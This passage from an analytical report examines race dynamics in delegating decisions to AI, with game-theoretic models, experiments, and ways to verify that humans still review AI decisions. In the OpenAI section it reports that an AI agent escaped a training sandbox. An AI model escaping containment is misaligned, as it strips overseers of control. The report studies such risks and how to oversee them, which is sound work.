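If the training delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, the company can't lose much of its lead. Archimedes, another commenter, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to slow down too, can't tell which of them is right.

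The estimates also measure only lost time. Two weeks of testing could easily justify the delay if it revealed a serious flaw before the model began shaping its successors. It would help very little if the flaw appeared only in rare situations or after months of work.

### How OpenAI responded

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued for shared rules so that cautious developers aren't left behind. They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training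 sandbox.

In reply to an open letter from employees of AI developers, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might one day need to slow AI progress. Altman later told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, although agreement could be difficult, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

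OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on this and other measurements, but said one problem was that developers are hard to compare, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A limit on perplexity would also restrict a model's abilities without limiting how much research a company delegates to it. For example, two developers could have models with the same score while one reviewed every experiment and the other reviewed none.

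Altman and Brockman didn't say who would check that developers obeyed the limits, or what would happen if one broke them. A developer that suspected its rivals before the agreement would therefore still have reason to suspect them afterwards. They also defended commercial competition in the essay, arguing that it pushes the technology forward, offers people alternatives and makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power.

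### More developers, less restraint

Most of the games in this report have two players, but several companies are building advanced AI. The number of developers can determine whether suspicion matters at all.

Suppose the first developer to succeed wins a prize of 100. A developer that hurries, perhaps by letting AI run its research unchecked, is twice as likely to win as each careful developer. But if a hurried developer wins, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which the prize is destroyed and every developer loses 100. The tipping suspicion in the table is the probability that all the other developers are hurrying, assuming that either all of them are or none are.

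| Developers | Payoff to each if all are careful | Payoff to one that hurries alone | Payoff to each if all hurry | Tipping suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 56% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 26% |
| 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | −4.0 | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17.1 | −6.7 | None: always hurries |

With two developers, hurrying alone raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, which isn't worth the risk. With six, it raises the chance from 17% to 29%, a much bigger proportional gain, so each developer hurries even if it is sure the others are careful. Each then expects a net loss, although each would have expected to gain 16.7 if all six had been careful.

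Developers in this example know how many rivals they have and how dangerous hurrying is, but can't see who is hurrying. In reality, they may not know the number of rivals either. If a developer wrongly believes it has five serious competitors instead of three, it will hurry regardless of how much it trusts them. Rumours of a secret new project could therefore make developers hurry even if nobody thought the project was careless.

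Making developers pay for disasters they cause could restore restraint. If causing a disaster cost a developer a further 50, the tipping suspicion with six developers would be about 76%. This works only if the developer survives and can pay. Reducing the speed advantage from hurrying, or sharing the prize more evenly, would also help.

### Do rivals cause delegation or excuse it?

Developers would probably delegate some research to AI even if they had no competitors. A model that writes good code saves researchers' time whether or not another company has one, and the early uses that Amodei lists are useful for the same reason. Similarly, most firms in the surveys described earlier planned to use AI while believing that most of their competitors wouldn't.

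Developers also have an incentive to exaggerate the pressure from rivals. A company that wants to continue anyway can justify it by saying that its rivals won't stop, and outsiders can't easily check that claim. Even a sincere call for common rules can serve a company's interests, because such rules restrict its competitors too.

The pauses make it harder to argue that competition leaves developers no choice. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an escape, and Anthropic postponed pretraining even though it had no escape. Neither waited for a rival to do the same. A developer that can stop for several weeks on its own can presumably spend a few days checking an AI's experiments. But the pauses don't show that it could stop for a year, or that developers merely use rivals as an excuse.

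Rivals can also encourage caution. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Such a mistake would usually make a company safer. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

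Developers seem to compete mainly over how good their models are, so suspicion that a rival has delegated its research to AI is a weaker motive than the general fear of falling behind. A rival's delegation is worrying mostly as a sign that its models will soon improve faster. If OpenAI learned that people still did all of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic's models were just as good as before, OpenAI would have almost as much reason to hurry.

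AI's usefulness is a good reason to give it research tasks, but rivalry may affect how soon people stop checking the results. If Anthropic shortened or abandoned its waiting period soon after a rival released a stronger model, without new evidence that its own models were safe, that would suggest that the rival was the reason. Outsiders would learn of the change only if Anthropic announced it or someone inside revealed it.

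## Would knowing more about the rival slow the spiral or speed it up?

Knowing more about a rival would slow the spiral if a firm or military had overestimated how much the rival relies on AI, because it would feel less pressure to delegate. If it had underestimated the rival's reliance, learning the truth would alarm it and speed the spiral up.

The lender or navy in the earlier example has a tipping suspicion of 42%. If it is about to delegate because it sees a 50% chance that its rival has, learning that the chance is really 10% would make it wait. If it is waiting because it puts the chance at 30%, learning that the chance is really 60% would make it delegate.

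When a country overestimates its rival, as the United States did with Soviet missiles, learning the truth can slow the spiral. Companies seem to make the opposite mistake, since most firms in the European information experiments underestimated their competitors' use of AI. Suppose firms thought that 16% of their competitors had delegated when 28% had, the same error that euro-area firms made about investment in AI. If they responded to suspicion as in the first chain of the multiplier effect, telling them the truth would raise the share who delegate from 20% to 33%, even before they reacted to each other.

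Knowing more about the rival can also increase delegation when the actor's estimate was already correct. Suppose an actor correctly puts the chance that its rival is using AI at 30%. Without further information it always waits, but if it could find out for certain, it would delegate 30% of the time. An actor that correctly put the chance at 50% would always delegate without further information, but would delegate only half the time if it could find out. Both actors gain from knowing, with expected payoffs rising from 5.4 to 7.5 for the first and from 4 to 6.5 for the second. But in the first case, borrowers or civilians who would suffer from a failure might prefer the actor not to know.

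### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

These examples treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. When both sides learn about each other and respond, the result can be worse for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hits every team.

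A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how bad it is to lose. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety in this model is a reasonable stand-in for delegating early, since both reduce reliability to improve the chance of winning.

According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues later gave formulas for two sides that cover this race as a special case. With an enmity of 0.9, those formulas imply the following average risks of disaster.

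| Range of capabilities | Neither side knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

A side that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has little reason to cut safety to get ahead. If it knows only its own capability, it cuts safety when it is weak, so the danger comes from races in which both sides are weak. If both sides' capabilities are public, the danger comes from races in which they are nearly equal, because a small cut in safety then decides who wins.

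In the top row, each step towards more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. But in the bottom row, where capabilities vary less, the last step makes the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that as the range of capabilities widens, pairs of weak sides become rare faster than pairs of nearly equal sides, so the danger falls faster under private knowledge than under public knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if enmity is also high enough.

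Real organisations usually know something about their own systems, so the last two columns matter most for delegation. The difference between them is fairly small, but the average doesn't show how much the effect of public knowledge varies between pairs of rivals.

### Distant rivals and close rivals

Suppose the stronger side has a capability of 1.2 and enmity is 0.9. If each side knows only its own capability, the stronger side chooses a safety level of 0.63, which leaves a 37% risk of disaster whether its rival is far behind or just behind.

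Now suppose both capabilities are public, with the rival far behind at 0.3. The stronger side can choose full safety and still have a performance of 0.2. To beat that, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and winning would then be worth less than 0.1 to it on average. It already gets 0.1 if it lets the stronger side win safely, so it doesn't try, and there is no disaster.

If the rival is close behind, with a capability of 1.02, the stronger side can choose a safety of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which gives it a performance of 1.0. The rival could match this with a safety of 0.02, but winning would then be worth 0.02, the same as it gets if the stronger side wins (0.1 × 0.2). If the stronger side were any more careful, the rival would prefer to overtake it. With a safety of 0.2, the race carries an 80% risk of disaster. In general, the stronger side's safety is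 the gap between the capabilities divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

All this assumes that the better performer always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a lead in performance into a chance of winning. If the two sides' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

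Here *m* is *decisiveness*, how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Solving it for the two pairs of rivals above, with both capabilities public, gives these risks.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Disaster risk, distant rivals | Disaster risk, close rivals |
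|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 15% | 54% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

When decisiveness is 1, cutting safety gains a side so little that nobody does it. At 5, the distant rivals run some risk because the weaker side, whose safety is only 0.35, has about a one in five chance of winning. The close rivals are still in much more danger than the distant ones, but in less danger than they are when the better performer always wins.

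Emery-Xu and colleagues also simulated the average over all pairs of rivals, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At a decisiveness of 6, a capability lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. When decisiveness falls, nearly equal rivals quickly become more careful if they know they are nearly equal, but respond much less if each knows only its own capability.

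When firms delegate to AI, a slight advantage over rivals probably matters much more in some kinds of work than in others. In automated trading, a slightly faster system can take the whole trade, while a bank with slightly better lending software gains some customers and loses others. On this model, telling banks about each other's systems should be safer than telling trading firms about theirs.

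Decisiveness can also change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. American spending rose sharply, and a smaller share of it went to caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a response to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity.

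They add four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. The Space Race is their example of public knowledge and a small gap. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

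The cases fit the model loosely. It's hard to say who South Africa's close rival was. The missile race is the example of private knowledge and a large gap, but the United States wrongly believed it was behind. In the model, a side may not know its rival's capability, but it is never systematically wrong about it, so the missile race is better evidence for the simple rule about overestimates.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. With delegation, both sides may be running risky systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous whatever the sides know, because each benefits less from its own caution. Suppose neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. Each side then chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it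 would have chosen the maximum in that case.

### Knowing what a rival can do and knowing what it has delegated

"Public information" in these models means that each side knows how capable the other is. Each side chooses its own level of safety without seeing the other's choice, which it has to infer from their capabilities. Someone worried about a rival's delegation mostly wants to know the rival's safety choice, but hardly any of the models cover what happens when that choice becomes visible.

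News that a rival's AI is more capable than expected can make suspicion more dangerous, even if it doesn't reveal whether humans are still in control. Suppose a navy learns that its rival's missile defence software is better than it had thought, so that being second would lose it 20 instead of 12. Its tipping suspicion falls from 42% to 25%. If its suspicion is 30%, it would have waited before but now delegates, even though it hasn't learned whether the rival's crews still approve each shot. If it also learned that they do, its suspicion might fall to 5%, and it would wait despite the better software.

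Showing off a system without saying who controls it may therefore be worse than staying silent. AI developers come close to doing this whenever they release a model.

Knowledge of how much a rival delegates to AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of what its AI can do, because a crew can switch a system to automatic in a moment. So even perfect knowledge of what a rival did yesterday wouldn't eliminate suspicion.

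If rivals can see when a firm or military delegates to AI, the threat of retaliation can discourage it from delegating, as in the repeated games described earlier. But visibility can also spread delegation if rivals would rather copy it than retaliate, as players in the online race experiment tended to do.

### When talk is enough

If an actor can't see what its rival has delegated, it could ask. The answer is what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. There is an obvious reason to ignore it, because every actor would rather its rival waited, whatever its own plans, and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

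Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can nonetheless stop the multiplier effect. They add a step to their arms race game in which both sides simultaneously send a tough or soft message before choosing whether to arm. If the less cautious actors spoke toughly and the rest softly, the messages would be useless, because a tough message would lead the other side to arm and aggressive actors would therefore want to sound soft. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone would still arm in that case.

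Their solution divides actors into three groups by how much they would give up by moving early. The eager would give up the least, the cautious would give up the most, and the middling fall in between. The eager and the cautious both send conciliatory messages, and only the middling send tough ones.

| | Eager rival | Middling rival | Cautious rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager actor | Both delegate | Both delegate | Only the actor delegates |
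| Middling actor | Both delegate | Both wait | Both delegate |
| Cautious actor | Only the rival delegates | Both delegate | Both wait |

Eager actors signal restraint because they want to be the only ones ahead, and the signal makes a cautious rival wait. Cautious actors do the same because they want to avoid delegating, and they accept that an eager rival will sometimes take advantage of them.

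Middling actors mainly want to match their rival's choice. Sending a tough message guarantees a match, because both sides wait if both send one, and both delegate if only one side does. In the first chain, where costs run from 0 to 100, a middling actor with a cost of 25 expects to lose 23.4 if it sends a tough message, 23.6 if it sends a soft one and then delegates, and 26.7 if it sends a soft one and then waits.

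Without talk, everyone in that chain delegates. With talk, about 22% of actors are eager, 6% are middling and 71% are cautious. Both sides wait in 51% of encounters, only one delegates in 32%, and both delegate in 17%.

A soft message slightly raises the chance that the speaker is eager, from 22% to 24%, because it rules out only the middling group. But removing that group leaves a gap in the chain. The least cautious remaining actor that would like to wait has a tipping suspicion just above 24%, so it can wait, and so can every more cautious actor.

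The gap stops the chain only if actors who would delegate even against a rival they trusted are rare enough for the others to risk waiting. If these eager actors made up 0.1% of all actors instead of 2%, and the rest of the chain stayed the same, both sides would wait in 82% of encounters instead of 51%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share can approach 100% as eager actors become rarer still.

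Misjudging how rare eager actors are can be disastrous. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an eager actor sounding conciliatory is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one. The British couldn't easily judge Germany's true strength but thought trusting him was worth the risk.

Even when talk could work, it may fail, because there is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says. Talk also can't help when the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than doubts about the rival's intentions. And the strategy requires middling actors to sound threatening for a gain of only 0.2 in the example. It's hard to imagine a company announcing that it may remove human review in the hope that its competitor will announce the same, so that both can then keep the review.

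### Testing talk in the laboratory

People may not need such a complicated strategy. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the game on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, for money, against an anonymous partner. About 10% were aggressive, meaning they earned more from the hostile option whatever their partner did. Another 40% were almost as aggressive, and the remaining 50% were cautious. Players knew these shares and their own type, but not their partner's.

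Khan divided the players into four groups of 40. In two groups, partners could first chat by text for three minutes. Khan also varied whether the payoffs met the condition under which the theory predicts that everyone will choose the hostile option if they can't talk.

| | Hostile choices without chat | Hostile choices with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Condition not met | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Condition met | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

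Chat had a huge effect, but the condition made no significant difference, perhaps because, as Khan suggests, players didn't follow the long chain of reasoning behind it. The experiment also gave the condition little chance to matter. The payoffs imply that cautious players had a tipping suspicion of 67% in one version and 50% in the other. The other two types made up exactly half of the players, so even a cautious player who expected all of them to be hostile would only have been indifferent in the second version.

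The success of chat doesn't confirm Baliga and Sjöström's explanation either. Their actors exchange a single tough or soft message, while Khan's players could write almost anything, including promises and reasons. According to the instructions, each group of 40 had four aggressive players, yet only three people in each chat group made the hostile choice, so at least one aggressive player in each gave up a little money to keep the peace. That looks more like reluctance to betray someone they had just talked to than the strategy in the model.

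Earlier experiments that Khan reviews were less encouraging. Charness (2000) found that players who could send a short note about their plans often coordinated on the better outcome. But Clark and colleagues (2001) found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate no matter what they themselves chose, as is the case for two actors deciding whether to delegate.

Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's idea of a provocateur, by having a third party recommend a choice to the players. More players chose the hostile option in some versions, but none of the increases were statistically significant. Students playing for a few pounds may find it easier than rival militaries would to trust a partner and ignore a provocateur. Still, the experiment is a reason to think that direct conversation can achieve more than theory predicts when most people would rather wait.

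### When doubt prevents arming

Sometimes a state is safer if its rival stays uncertain. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. He told his inner circle that Iraq had none, but refused to remove all doubt in public because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

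In the model, a small power decides whether to acquire advanced weapons, and a big power decides whether to attack it. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist. An opportunist attacks an unarmed small power, but attacks an armed one only if it thinks the leader is likely to share the weapons with terrorists.

Suppose the big power has a 20% chance of being a dove, a 70% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 40 if it is attacked while armed, and the weapons cost 20. If inspectors always reveal whether the small power is armed, then staying unarmed carries an 80% chance of attack and an expected loss of 80. Arming reduces the expected loss to 24 (20 + 0.1 × 40), because only a hawk would still attack, so the small power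 arms.

Without inspections, the big power can't tell whether the small power is armed, so it is equally likely to attack either way. If the chance of attack is below one in three, the small power loses more by arming than it gains. It can therefore sometimes stay unarmed and rely on the big power's doubt for protection. If it always did this, the big power would work it out and attack. In equilibrium, the small power arms just often enough to keep the chance of attack at one in three.

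In this example, inspections make the small power certain to arm, while doubt makes it arm only some of the time. But doubt also leads to mistakes, such as an opportunist attacking a country that turns out to be armed. The small power loses 33 on average under ambiguity and 24 under full disclosure. It can't simply reveal its weapons to avoid the larger loss, because the big power might conclude that its leader was the sort who would share them.

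Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity benefits every kind of big power only if weapons are moderately expensive. If they are very expensive, the small power won't arm even under inspection, so ambiguity has no advantage. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and an opportunistic big power would rather know whether it has.

This argument could apply to automated retaliation. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might deter one by keeping it unclear whether its forces would respond automatically. If inspectors proved that people still had to give the order, the state might actually automate the response. But in this model, ambiguity does least to prevent arming when arming is cheap, and removing human control from an existing system can be cheap.

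Ambiguity about whether a rival uses AI is more dangerous when the other side fears being second to automate. A lender that hints it has automated its lending decisions has no attack to deter, and it gives its competitors a reason to automate theirs. The hint would discourage them only in a market where firms back down when a rival moves first. Between two nuclear powers, the doubt that stops one from attacking may also persuade it to automate its own response.

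## Can anyone check how much a rival has delegated?

A navy would have trouble proving to its rivals that its crews still approve every shot. The ship carries the same missiles either way, and a sailor can turn the approval requirement on or off in seconds. An outsider would likewise see no difference between a trader who approves each order the software proposes and one who lets it trade alone, or between an AI laboratory where someone reads each experiment plan and one where the experiments run unread.

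Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, points out that making a weapon fully autonomous eventually requires only flipping a software switch, and asks how anyone could tell that a given system wasn't operating autonomously at a given time. Lawfare similarly describes lethal autonomy as sometimes "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

Missiles in silos were much easier to check because they stayed in one place, where satellites could count them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that improved satellites explain why American and Soviet talks on freezing their arsenals failed in 1964 but similar talks later succeeded. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to check because they were smaller and their launchers could move at night, so the two countries needed inspections when they banned them in 1987. Delegation is harder still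 to check, because there is no object to count or construction to watch.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of weapons technology by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the two versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, arms control requires intrusive inspections that states find too risky to allow. The paper calls this the "dead zone" for arms control. Almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons, has remained outside arms control, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for AI.

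An agreement on delegation would require less than the agreements in that study. It wouldn't limit who could own AI, and inspectors wouldn't need to understand an algorithm to find out whether a person had approved its decision. But they would have to distinguish two military uses of the same machine, and to know whether the person approving decisions really considers them and whether the machine will still be set the same way next month.

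### How good does a check have to be?

An unreliable check can still be useful. The lender or navy in the earlier example delegates if its suspicion is above 5/12, or about 42%. Suppose its suspicion is 50%, and it can use a check that catches 70% of rivals that have delegated but wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't.

Out of 100 such rivals, 15 of the 50 that have delegated pass the check, as do 45 of the 50 that haven't. Since only 15 of the 60 that pass have delegated, a clean result lowers the actor's suspicion from 50% to 25%, and the actor waits. A check that caught only about 36% of delegating rivals would have been just enough to make the actor wait.

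The required catch rate rises quickly with suspicion.

| Suspicion before the check | Catch rate needed for a clean result to restore waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 93% |

Rivals that distrust each other most therefore need the best checks, and they are also the least likely to let each other's inspectors in.

Several mediocre checks can replace one good one. If suspicion starts at 80%, one clean result from the 70% check lowers it to 57%, which isn't enough. A second clean result lowers it to 31%. This works only if the two checks can fail independently. If both rely on the same computer records, a rival that forges the records will pass both, so the second result adds nothing.

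More checks also mean more false alarms. An innocent rival has a 19% chance of failing at least one of two such checks, and a 47% chance of failing at least one of six. One alarm from the 70% check raises suspicion from 50% to almost 88%, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate an alarm before either acted on it.

A check that finds no delegation also goes out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a rival that hasn't delegated will do so. If a check had lowered the actor's suspicion to 25%, it would be back to about 42% after five months, and the actor would need another check before then. A missile treaty can allow longer gaps between inspections because building missiles takes time.

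None of the proposals below includes a measured detection rate for delegation, so these figures show only what inspectors would have to aim for.

### What inspectors could look at

| What they check | What it shows | What it exposes | How a rival could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of approvals | Who approved each action, and how quickly | Targets or customers, and reaction times | Approve everything unread, or leave some systems off the record |
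| Staffing and procedures | Whether there are enough people to review the decisions | Shortages of staff | Employ reviewers who don't review |
| Exercises | How crews work while observers are present | Tactics | Work differently in a war |
| Sites and software | Which modes a system has | Computer code and other secrets nearby | Change the software afterwards |
| AI chips | How much computing takes place, and sometimes what kind | Models and data, unless the method hides them | Use few chips, or hidden ones |
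| Whistleblowers | What insiders see every day | Anything an insider knows | Tell few people and punish leaks |
| Audited company disclosures | The share of decisions that people review | How the business works | Define "review" loosely |

Records of approvals come closest to showing how much a rival has delegated. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled the attacks made by armed uncrewed vehicles. An armed force can secure a record by computing a short code from it, called a cryptographic hash, and giving the code to an outside body while keeping the record secret. If someone later questions an attack, the force can hand over the record of that attack alone, and anyone can recompute the code to check whether the record has changed.

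Such records are more useful for settling an argument about a past attack than for reassuring a rival in peacetime, when there may be no attacks to examine. A recorded approval also proves only that somebody pressed a button, not that they considered the strike carefully. Records from the Israeli targeting system Lavender, described earlier, would have shown an officer approving every strike, but also whether the officer took 20 seconds to do it, so the timing could be more informative than the approval.

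Inspectors can estimate how much human review is possible from the number of decisions and the number of staff. If a lender makes 10,000 loans a day and employs 20 loan officers who each work eight hours, they have less than a minute per loan, which is too little time to read each file, even if the lender's rules require it. A large staff is weaker evidence that people are making the decisions, since the officers may approve whatever the software recommends.

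Observers at an exercise could measure how fast a system responds, which can expose delegation more easily than it can rule it out. If a missile defence system fires a tenth of a second after detecting a target, no person approved that shot. But a slow response doesn't prove that somebody did, because a programmer can add a delay. A navy could also hide an automatic mode by leaving it off during the exercise.

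Gubrud and Altmann propose combining verification methods. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they note that the amount of checking a treaty needs may depend on how much the weapons matter militarily and how hard it is to tell banned systems from permitted ones. Their summary, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds routine inspections wherever states develop, test, make, store or use remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. It leaves larger violations to national intelligence agencies. They conclude that no state should find cheating worth the risk, since the military benefits are uncertain. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a state that suspects its rival of having a faster system may not think the benefits are uncertain.

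### What chips can and can't show

Most recent technical proposals are about the chips that run large AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the data that passes between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
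- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. The three that depend on technology can probably be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems, but states could start using the other three with little preparation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also find that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for this.

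Newer papers address parts of the problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia chip matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how a computing cluster's operator could prove that it ran nothing undeclared there. The method doesn't cover whether the declared work obeyed the rules or whether the operator has another cluster.

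These methods were designed to answer other questions, and they can't detect delegation directly. A chip draws the same current whether or not anybody reads its output before acting on it. The model, the data and the code can all be as declared even if the person who used to approve the decisions no longer does.

Many delegated decisions also need very little computing. A drone that chooses its own targets, for example, may carry one small chip. Baker and colleagues limit their report to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledge that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that outsiders can detect facilities with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and says the figure comes from a single analysis.

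Chip monitoring is more useful for checking on AI developers, whose research needs large clusters. Inspectors could combine it with staffing figures. If a developer runs 20,000 AI agents and has 400 researchers, each researcher has an average of 50 agents to oversee and can't be checking all of their work closely.

It could also help check promises about when a developer will use a model. During the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised, for example, inspectors could use chip records to confirm that a new model had barely run. If it had run more than that, they would find it harder to tell whether it was doing safety research, which the promise allows, or helping to make later models more capable, which it doesn't.

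*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research itself. Some are for finding covert projects, and others are for monitoring declared organisations or chips. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

### Relying on insiders

People who work with a system know whether anyone really reviews its decisions, so whistleblowers could reveal delegation that inspecting chips can't. Suppose each person who knows about secret delegation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 12 sailors know, there is an 11% chance that at least one will report it that year. If a lender has removed 200 loan officers from its decisions, the chance is 87%.

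If a side thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has delegated, a year's silence would persuade it to go back to waiting only if about 45 people would know about the delegation, assuming the same 10% rate of false alarms as before. If its suspicion starts at 80%, about 180 people would have to know. Delegation can be hard to keep secret at first, because everyone who loses a role in the decisions knows about it. Once those people have left, few insiders remain.

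The assumption that people report independently is too optimistic for a secretive state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its size stayed hidden until one of them defected. Most employees kept quiet because they were afraid, were loyal or didn't know the programme's full extent. Baker and colleagues likewise say that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

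Companies are easier to check than militaries because a regulator can demand their records. American regulators caught Presto Automation exaggerating how much work it had delegated to AI, and the same kind of evidence could expose a company that hid its delegation.

An auditor could publish the share of a lender's decisions that a person reviewed, along with the average time each review took. Without the time, the share would be easy to inflate, since a lender could count 500 loans that an officer approved with one click as reviewed. Competitors would learn how much the lender had delegated without seeing its software or customer data. Annual audits would still be too slow for a lender that can switch to automatic approval overnight, so the auditor would need continuous access to the records.

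### When reassurance is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of a rival cheating can't fully explain why states rarely limit their weapons, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. States often refuse because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy.

An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they have learned than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides will not reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

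In the lender or navy example, each side gets 4 if both delegate and 9 if both wait, so a deal to wait is worth 5 to each. Suppose the access needed for a 36% catch rate would leak secrets worth 2, and the access needed for an 84% catch rate would leak secrets worth 8. Rivals whose suspicion is 50% can then make a deal, but rivals whose suspicion is 80% can't, because they would need the 84% catch rate to be reassured, and the secrets leaked would be worth more than the deal.

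Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little war material the country had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

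Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. As the previous section described, Baliga and Sjöström argue that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep his enemies unsure whether he had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman think he was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that handled both his personal security and the hiding of weapons. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. A navy that won't show its control room to a rival may have equally good reasons unrelated to delegation.

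The trade-off looks severe for military delegation, because proof of human control can reveal a weakness. If approval records show that crews take 12 seconds to authorise a shot, a rival can stop worrying that the decision is automated, but it also learns that an attack lasting less than 12 seconds would get through. If the records show that drones wait for a pilot's approval by radio, the rival learns that jamming the radio would stop them. The British stocks were at least a separate secret from the one inspectors wanted to check, whereas here the same records reveal both the human control and the weakness.

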